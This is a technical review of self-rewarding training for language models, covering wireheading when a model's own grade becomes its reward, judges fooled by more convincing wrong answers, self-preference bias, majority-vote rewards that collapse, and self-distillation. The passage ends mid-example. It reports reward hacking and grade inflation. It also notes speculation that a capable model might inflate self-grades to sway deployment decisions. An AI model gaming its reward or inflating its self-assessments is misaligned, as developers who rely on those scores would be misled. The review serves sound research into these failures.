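A language model can have its own delusion box if its grade for an answer becomes its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

- In Control, the model answers and an external score supplies the reward.
- In Honest, the model also gives its answer a grade between 0 and 1, but the reward ignores the grade and still comes from the external score.
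- In Selfgrade, the model's grade is the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

Under Selfgrade, a model that grades its answer 1 earns full reward, whatever the answer. Always giving a 1 therefore earns more reward than honest grading for any model that is sometimes wrong. The reward also contains no information about the answer unless the grade already depends on the answer, so it may do nothing to raise accuracy.

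Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 under Selfgrade, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Both were around 0.20 in Control. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It reached about 0.92 on summaries under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. It was about 0.20 on film reviews under Selfgrade, and near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic under Honest.

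Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed most of the inflation on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, but less than half of it on summaries. The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret because accuracy for summaries meant word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. The Honest reward also never penalised a wrong grade, so nothing trained the model to grade well.

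Inflated grades do not always come with poor work. Mistral inflated its grades under Selfgrade but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Africa and Ting add, without testing it, that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when training ignores them, if it knew that people use those grades to decide whether to deploy it.

Unlike Selfgrade, practical loops usually have the model mark several answers to the same question, then train it to prefer the ones with higher marks. Giving every answer full marks then has no effect, because training depends only on the differences between marks.

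### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the best-known recipe of this kind. They began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. Each round then had four steps:

1. **Generate.** A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the learner samples four answers to each.
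2. **Judge.** The learner marks every answer out of five. It does this three times and averages the marks.
3. **Pair.** The answer with the highest mark becomes "chosen" and the one with the lowest "rejected". If the marks are equal, the pair is dropped.
4. **Train.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

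The updated model then writes and judges the answers for the next round, so the judge changes along with the learner. Yuan and colleagues hoped that both would improve, and over two rounds both did. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. As a judge, it put 81.7% of answer pairs in the same order as people did, up slightly from 78.7%.

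The model improved at answering general requests but not at arithmetic. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts contained little of this kind of reasoning. The marking instructions may also have contributed, since none of their five criteria (relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise) explicitly requires a correct answer. The average answer also became 2.3 times as long. Blind human comparisons on 50 prompts favoured the later models too, though Yuan and colleagues did the rating themselves. They noted that longer answers often get higher marks, and left open whether the loop could produce reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended improvement.

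A later study found that the loop can also run out of signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. The DPO update explains why this matters:

update = β × (1 − σ(m)) × (∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected))

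Here β is a constant, m measures how much more strongly the model prefers the chosen answer than a reference model does, and σ maps m into the range from 0 to 1. The last bracket gives the direction of the update. As the model improves, its worst answers come to resemble its best, so the two gradients nearly cancel and learning stops.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose taking rejected answers from the original model and chosen answers from a temporary "future" model trained one step ahead, so that the two sets stay apart in time. With a similar amount of compute, this raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 19.7% to 29.4%. But the current model still grades all the answers. If its grades favour certain errors, a stronger training signal will make the model learn those errors faster.

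### More convincing, no more correct

School mathematics allows a direct test of self-grading because each problem has one right answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K in a loop much like that of Yuan and colleagues. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds with three random seeds and audited the results against a hidden anchor, a set of correct answers kept out of training and hidden from both the model and the judge.

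On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy was 73.5 points. In a longer run of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

The judge was also the model in training, so it might have become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, frozen model judge the wrong answers on a 128-question subset. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from afterwards, so training had made the errors more convincing. The later wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

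In an oracle control, Zhou kept the data and algorithm but rewarded answers for exactly matching the correct one instead of for winning the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely moved, so the judge's reward, not DPO itself, caused the inflation.

Other models found the new errors more convincing too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | TPR − FPR before | TPR − FPR after |
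|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the learner's own family and size) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

These figures come from the seed with the mildest result for the three-family panel. Across three seeds, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

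One sign of a learned exploit is that its advantage disappears under an unfamiliar scorer. Here some of the advantage remained, most clearly with Gemma, probably because the unfamiliar scorers were also language models rating a finished answer by how it looked. The exact-match check, which ignores appearance, showed no improvement.

The same explanation accounts for the panel's weakness. If the three judges erred independently, the chance that all of them accepted a wrong answer would be 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%. The actual rate was 55%, because the same answers tend to fool all three. Zhou proves that when every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the false-positive rate of any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns acceptance into rejection. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised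 the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Inflation did not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both learner and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy was flat in all five. Inflation was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles. Llama accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, so training had few accepted errors to reinforce.

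### The headline result suppressed reasoning

Qwen3-4B normally solves far more than 20% of these problems. Zhou lowered its accuracy on purpose by turning off its step-by-step thinking and demanding a short, fixed-format reply. The purpose was to study a model that is often wrong, because errors limit how large the gap can become. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so

gap = pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

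Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but for scores on the same answers it is true by definition. The informative result is how close a loop comes to it:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reasoning, variants of GSM8K | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
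| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

When models used ordinary reasoning on mathematics, starting at 76% to 88% accuracy, the gaps were only 8.6 to 12.5 points. The figure of 73.5 therefore shows what can happen, but it is not an estimate for a typical loop.

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the single-seed run with ordinary reasoning on GSM8K variants, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. But most answers were right, and the judge accepted nearly all of those, so only about one in ten accepted answers would be wrong. The filter still improved the data in that run, but it hardly did in the suppressed runs, where it accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

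The danger returns when a task is hard even with full reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, but when it judged its own programs before any training, the pass rate it gave was 27.5 points above the real one. Zhou then generated 16 programs per problem and selected the one the judge rated highest. The gap grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap depends on how hard the task is for the particular model, however. On hard competition mathematics, where Qwen3-4B got 64% right, the gap before training was 8.6 points.

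Using judges that reason may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that did not reason earned high rewards, but scores from a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, revealed severe reward hacking by those models. When the training judges did reason, the larger judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Because the larger judge is also a language model, its higher scores could mean either that the answers improved or that they became more persuasive to judges in general.

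### Making the judge answer first

The judge in Zhou's loop still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to work out the problem independently and reject anything uncertain. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before making any comparison, and to accept only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

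Under the first instruction, nothing tied the verdict to a separate calculation, and the judge could go along with the working in front of it. Under the second, a wrong answer passes only if the judge commits to the same wrong answer. If the judge solves the problem independently of the candidate,

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7% if it had relied only on its own solutions. Under the first instruction the rate was 71.9%, so the candidate answers must have been influencing its verdicts. The strictest way to enforce independence is to hide the candidate answer until the judge has finished its own solution. When tested this way on the full set, the judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

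The method also worked as a training reward. Across three seeds, a judge that solved the problems blind accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

The method takes more computing, since the judge must solve every problem. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, while the blind solver could write up to 2,048. The method also needs a final answer that can be compared exactly, which an essay or a summary does not have.

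The judge must also be able to do the task. On the programming problems, the judge answered first by committing to a sketch of an algorithm. This cut the gap under best-of-16 selection from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

A judge that relies on its own answer may also reject correct ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examined how well language models find errors in answers without the source material. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers as faulty when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question, apparently because the question brought out the judge's own belief and it checked the answer against that.

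Zhou's results probably also make the method look better than it is. The same model got 93% right as a judge but only about 20% as a learner, because the learner was not allowed to reason, so most of its mistakes were ones the judge would not make. If the learner already reasoned at full length, the judge would fail on many of the same problems, often in the same way. An error the model habitually makes would then match the judge's answer and pass, and a correct but unusual answer would fail. Zhou acknowledges that the guarantee weakens when the learner's and judge's errors are strongly correlated.

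### Favouring one's own text or plausible text

Zhou's figures suggest that judges accept wrong answers mainly because the answers look right, rather than because the judge wrote them. Before training, Gemma accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers (76.4%) than Qwen did (65.1%). If authorship were the main cause, switching to a different judge should help a great deal, but training Qwen against a Llama judge still left a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 when Qwen judged itself.

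Authorship may still matter in other settings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured it on pairs of answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders, and the bias was

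bias = share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − share of pairs by two other models in which it chose a designated answer both times

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Models that were good at recognising quality were not necessarily impartial.

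Two features of the method make these numbers uncertain. The scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also does not fully remove the effect of a judge's stylistic preferences. A judge that favours long answers and writes them will often choose its own, but in pairs written by other models, the designated answer is equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one. That judge would show a positive bias even if it rated the same text just as highly when another model wrote it.

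The evidence for bias is weaker where answers can be checked. When Roytburg and colleagues re-examined self-preference results using a control they had built, half of the results lost statistical significance. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used trusted judgements of quality as a reference, reports less self-preference in larger models. However, Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to favour their own answer in the rarer cases where it was wrong.

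*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models defend their own text. Four mid-sized models wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke a rule, a program confirmed that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation, and a different model did so in a fresh one. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

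The study cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison between authors and outsiders is also noisy, because the other models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they were reviewing. A missing capital letter is easy to confirm, so a preference had little room to sway the decision, much less than with the open-ended requests Yang and colleagues used.

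The evidence supports a real but inconsistent authorship effect. It varies in direction from model to model, appears mostly where quality is a matter of judgement, and shrinks when a judge can check a definite answer. Remedies also depend on the task. Chen and colleagues reduced harmful self-preference on checkable problems by having the judge reason at length first. Yang and colleagues tested general requests and found that asking for reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly. They cut it by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models by having the judge give separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking a majority vote.

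When the learner writes every candidate, the judge's preference for familiar-looking answers is the one that matters. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, 60% to 65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers. The correct solutions they rejected in competition mathematics often used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation. A loop with such a judge would discard some of the correct solutions that differ most from what the model usually writes.

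## Rewards based on confidence or majority agreement

A developer can train a model without a judge by having it answer each question many times and rewarding the answer it gives most often. Answers that recur tend to be right, and many reinforcement-learning methods already sample a batch of answers per question, so counting them takes almost no extra compute. But all the answers come from one model, so if it often makes the same error, that error can be the most common answer and be rewarded.

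### The reward formulas

Let p(a) be the share of sampled answers to a question that end in the final answer *a*. The majority-vote reward is

r(a) = 1 if *a* is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

The frequency reward gives partial credit instead:

r(a) = p(a)

Confidence rewards use the model's own probabilities instead of comparing answers. Some reward the log-probability of the whole text, and others reward low entropy at each word. They also work on tasks such as essay writing, which have no final answer to count.

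In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers, and rewarded agreement with the majority answer. They sampled 64 answers per question to find the majority and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

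On any one question, the vote accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones if the majority is right. If the majority is wrong, the vote accepts wrong answers and rejects every correct one, so its true-positive rate is zero.

### Reweighting answers by their own frequency

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and another wrong answer 10% of the time. A selector keeps each answer with a probability equal to its share, and the model then learns to imitate the kept set exactly. Each share is multiplied by itself and rescaled:

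new p(a) = p(a)² / (sum of all the squared shares)

| | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| After one round | 0.595 | 0.381 | 0.024 |
| After two rounds | 0.709 | 0.290 | 0.001 |
| After four rounds | 0.973 | 0.027 | below 0.001 |

If the most common answer is correct, the same numbers mean that accuracy rises from 50% to 71% in two rounds. The rule works the same way whether or not that answer is correct.

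Suppose there are 100 questions with these shares, and the majority answer is right on 70 of them. Average accuracy starts at 47%, reaches 58% after two rounds and then approaches 70%. A chart of average accuracy would show steady progress while the right answers to the other 30 questions disappeared.

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote also pushes the model towards its initial most common answer, but through a slightly different update. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a model that maximises the vote reward minus a penalty of weight β for moving away from its previous version. The ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the common wrong answer in the example rises from 50% to 73% after one update and 88% after two. The other answers shrink by the same factor, so the right answer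 stays four times as common as the rare wrong one, whereas squaring eliminates the rarest answers first. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer's share tends to 1, provided it remains the majority answer and every update raises its share.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that was right or wrong. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

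### What the convergence guarantees promise

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. The reward in their theory is the log-probability the current model gives its own response. With a penalty of weight 1, the ideal update squares each share, as in the table. (Their shares belong to whole responses, not final answers.)

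The theorem limits how often the final model is unsure of its favourite response. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here *n* is the number of samples per round, *T* is the number of rounds, *c* is the lowest probability the model ever gives its most likely response, and γ measures that response's lead over the runner-up. The starting model affects the result only through κ₀, the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability it gives its most likely response. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with *T*, so low initial confidence soon has little effect.

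The bound depends on the model's confidence, not on whether its answers are correct. A "poor" start means an unconfident one, and the process converges to the model's own preferred answer. In the worked example, κ improves from 2.0 to 1.7 and then 1.4 as the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency, not as fitting an outside preference.

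The result still explains why such a loop can settle instead of degrading into noise, and it implies that accuracy rises wherever the model's most probable answer is already right. It does not directly cover loops where the model writes out a mark for each answer, since those marks need not follow its probabilities.

### Why wrong votes can still help

In the example with 100 questions, accuracy can never exceed the 70% that the starting model would get by voting, but Zuo and colleagues found that trained models beat the starting model's majority vote. The example treats each question separately, whereas in a real model all questions share the same weights, so training on one can change the answers to others. When He and colleagues trained on six single problems whose highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

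Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In a batch of practical size, a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the model the same way. The researchers compared the updates produced by votes and by true answers in five models. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two updates was 1 within the margin of error, meaning they pointed in the same direction.

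They then flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, which left the direction unchanged. Flipping 20% by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, cut the cosine to 0.29, and flipping 30% by that rule made it negative. Confidence rewards favour the same kind of answer on every question, and one of them scored 0.90, or 0.97 after controlling for length.

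Training on majority votes also corrected some wrong majorities. Among 66 hard test problems where the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But majority accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with training on votes, compared with 84.5% with training on true answers. Doubling the batch in a shorter comparison did not close the gap, so the explanation for single updates does not account for whole runs.

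### Early gains followed by collapse

Longer runs with majority-vote rewards fail in a way that a 20-step run is too short to show. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with these rewards on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. A model that gives the same answer every time receives the maximum reward because it always matches the majority.

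He et al. found the same rise and fall with five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, though the symptoms differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Degradation was slowest with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards word predictions that are far from uniform. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

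Part of the cause lies in how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if a share *v* of the answers agree, their scores become

majority: +√((1 − v)/v)  others: −√(v/(1 − v))

When 15 of 16 answers agree, each of the 15 scores +0.26 and the dissenting answer scores −3.9. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty for a dissenting answer grows without limit as consensus strengthens, even when that answer is right.

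A second cause is the shared weights that make wrong votes harmless early on. He and colleagues found training on up to 128 problems stable, while sets of 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models each question as having a preference *z* between two answers:

rate of change of z = (η/N) × F(z) + η × λ² × (average of F over all N questions)

F is the push towards the current majority answer, η is the learning rate, and λ measures how strongly the questions share a common tendency, such as a habit of answering with a certain number. With more questions, the model settles on an answer to each one more slowly, but the common tendency grows at the same rate, so it has more time to take over before the model settles. In a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring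 it brought collapse back. Ding's predictions from the untrained network ranked runs by their risk of collapse but underestimated how often it would happen.

Ding's result is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' if a small shared error grows over time. Wilson and colleagues found that vote errors at different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated somewhat faster than expected by chance.

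Average accuracy can also hide damage before any collapse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models' accuracy on individual problems. Across two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were reliably solvable from the start, 21.6% lost accuracy and only 0.7% were newly learned. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, even though its average accuracy on that benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Among the problems it ended up failing, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on only 0.8% of the problems.

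Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of labelled problems to find when accuracy peaks. Lin and colleagues propose tracking how often a question's majority answer changes between steps, a warning sign that needs no labels. This rate rises while no answer clearly leads and falls once one dominates. The fall comes before accuracy visibly drops, but it doesn't show whether the dominant answer is correct.

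### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separate the ways a self-reward can go wrong. Their three measures compare the reward actually used with the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- **Noise** is the average absolute difference between the reward used and the true reward.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward used and the reward the model would have given its own answer.
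- **Skew** is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio that random errors would produce, which is accuracy / (1 − accuracy). A negative value means too much over-reward.

In the worked example, the vote has a noise of 0.90, because it rewards the common wrong answer and not the right one, while the frequency reward has a noise of 0.50. If the 50% answer is the right one, the vote's noise is zero and the frequency reward's is 0.42. Partial credit therefore limits the harm when the majority is wrong but weakens the signal when it is right. Coupling equals 1 for both rewards by construction, so it is informative only for designs that use something besides the model's own samples.

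Tan and colleagues varied noise, coupling and the type of reward error separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic. They started from true rewards and added errors of a chosen kind. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. Stronger coupling helped when the model's majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. With total noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers (over-reward) did more harm than withholding rewards from correct ones (under-reward), because it teaches the error rather than just weakening a useful signal.

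In a further test, they used the true answers to correct some of the vote's mistakes during training:

| Mistakes corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting fewer than a third of the over-rewards helped as much as correcting every under-reward. Some of this difference arises because over-rewards were more common, so the comparison at constant noise is better evidence that an over-reward does more harm than an under-reward.

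### What an ensemble can correct

Their remedy, RLER, trains several copies of a model and pools their answers. By default there are two copies, which learn from different questions. The reward blends the pooled vote with the pooled frequency:

reward = α × vote + (1 − α) × frequency

The weight α is higher when the ensemble is more confident in its majority answer. When confidence is low, RLER also trains on fewer of the majority's answers. At the end, the developer merges the copies into one model.

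The table compares two experiments, one with two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and one with four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic. "Solved at least once" means within eight attempts in mathematics and within 16 in arithmetic.

| | Mathematics: average accuracy | Mathematics: solved at least once | Arithmetic: average accuracy | Arithmetic: solved at least once |
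|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Frequency reward | 27.1% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Most accurate self-reward baseline | 35.3% | 51.2% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Verified rewards | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

The best baseline in mathematics was *Co-rewarding* (2025), which makes the reward less dependent on the current model. RLER beat it by 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) and came within 1.4 points (3.6%) of verified rewards. On arithmetic, RLER remained 21.7 points behind verified rewards. Every self-reward method reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once, though RLER reduced it least.

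Pooling accounted for most of RLER's gain on arithmetic. A vote across the ensemble scored 67.6%, compared with 57.4% for a single model's vote. Pooling helps when the models make different errors. Suppose two models each give the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If their wrong answers differ, the pooled shares are 40% for the right answer and 25% for each wrong one, so the right answer wins. If both models give the same wrong answer, it keeps its 50% share and still wins. Squaring the pooled shares then reproduces the table in the worked example.

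RLER's copies all start from the same model, so they begin with the same misconceptions and differ only because of chance and the questions they train on. In the mathematics experiment, the ensemble's vote was 0.5 points more accurate than its average member at the start of training, 4.9 points more accurate 40% of the way through and 2.1 points more accurate at the end. With the total number of samples fixed, accuracy was 37.5% with two copies, 37.6% with four and 37.2% with eight. When the pooled majority was wrong, the training rewards were still off by an average of 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1.

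Models from different families would probably share fewer errors. Because each model answers the question itself, a persuasive wrong answer cannot sway it as it can sway a panel of judges. The models could still have learned the same misconception from similar training text. Tan and colleagues did not test mixed families. The nearest evidence comes from Wilson and colleagues, who found that errors from a shared rule did not average out, however large the batch. Those errors were shared across questions, but averaging works the same way for errors shared across models.

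Encouraging variety within one model has a similar limit. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a single question that a bonus treating all answers alike cannot change how they rank by probability. It can keep the right answer from disappearing but cannot make it more likely than a wrong answer that started out more common. They tested a bonus for rare answers on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. With the bonus, the right answer appeared among 32 samples for 71.0% of problems, against 56.1% without it. But accuracy on a single attempt was 36.5%, compared with 48.1% for the plain majority vote.

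When a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 answers, its pick was correct on 60.3% of problems for the original model, 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus, and 52.6% for the model trained without it. A developer who has a good scoring model may therefore do better to apply it to the original model's answers than to train on votes first.

Correcting a wrong majority requires evidence from outside the vote. In *JURY-RL*, the answer with the most votes earns the reward only if it passes a formal proof check. This can prevent a popular error from being rewarded, but a correct answer that loses the vote is never checked.

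## Self-distillation from a copy that has seen the answer

Some training sets come with worked solutions, which supply the outside evidence that a majority vote lacks. On-policy self-distillation uses them without a judge or a larger model. The student writes an attempt at a problem, and a copy of the same model that can also see the solution serves as its teacher. ("On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts.)

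The method takes little compute. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 50 steps in 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO with checked answers took 114 GPU-hours. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 38.0% with self-distillation and to 37.1% with GRPO.

### How the teacher scores each token

In the standard version, which Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a round goes as follows:

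1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, sees the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. A formula measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
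4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average distance. The teacher stays fixed.

The usual distance is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, given the problem, the solution and the attempt so far. The student's probability, p_S(v), depends only on the problem and the attempt so far. The logarithm is positive where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and the factor p_T(v) gives the most weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher. D is zero only when the two distributions match. The gradient for the student's score on each token is proportional to p_S(v) − p_T(v), so training lowers a token's score where the student's probability is higher than the teacher's and raises it where it is lower.

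Suppose that after some step the student gives "So" 50%, "Wait" 30% and everything else 20%, while the teacher gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. D is then about 0.37. Training pushes "So" up with a strength of 0.40 and "Wait" down with a strength of 0.25. (The standard method also caps each token's term in the sum, which this example leaves out.)

Self-distillation trains on every attempt, right or wrong, whereas a judge or a vote accepts or rejects whole answers. The bias lies in how strongly each token is taught, so counting accepted and rejected answers would not reveal it. If the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, like the student's, the two would start with identical token probabilities and the student would learn nothing. The first update therefore comes entirely from the effect of the extra text in the teacher's prompt, which changes how the teacher writes as well as the information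 it can use.

### Confidence learned from hindsight

A model that is given the solution has little uncertainty to express, so it assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to use them less too, even though it will have to work without the solution.

An invented example shows the danger. A problem asks how many posts a 40-metre fence needs, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. Before training, the student writes:

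> 40 / 5 = 8, so 8 posts. Wait, that counts the gaps. A 5-metre fence has one gap but needs 2 posts, so there is always one more post than gaps. The answer is 9.

After training on other problems with a teacher that knew their answers, it writes:

> 40 / 5 = 8. The fence needs 8 posts.

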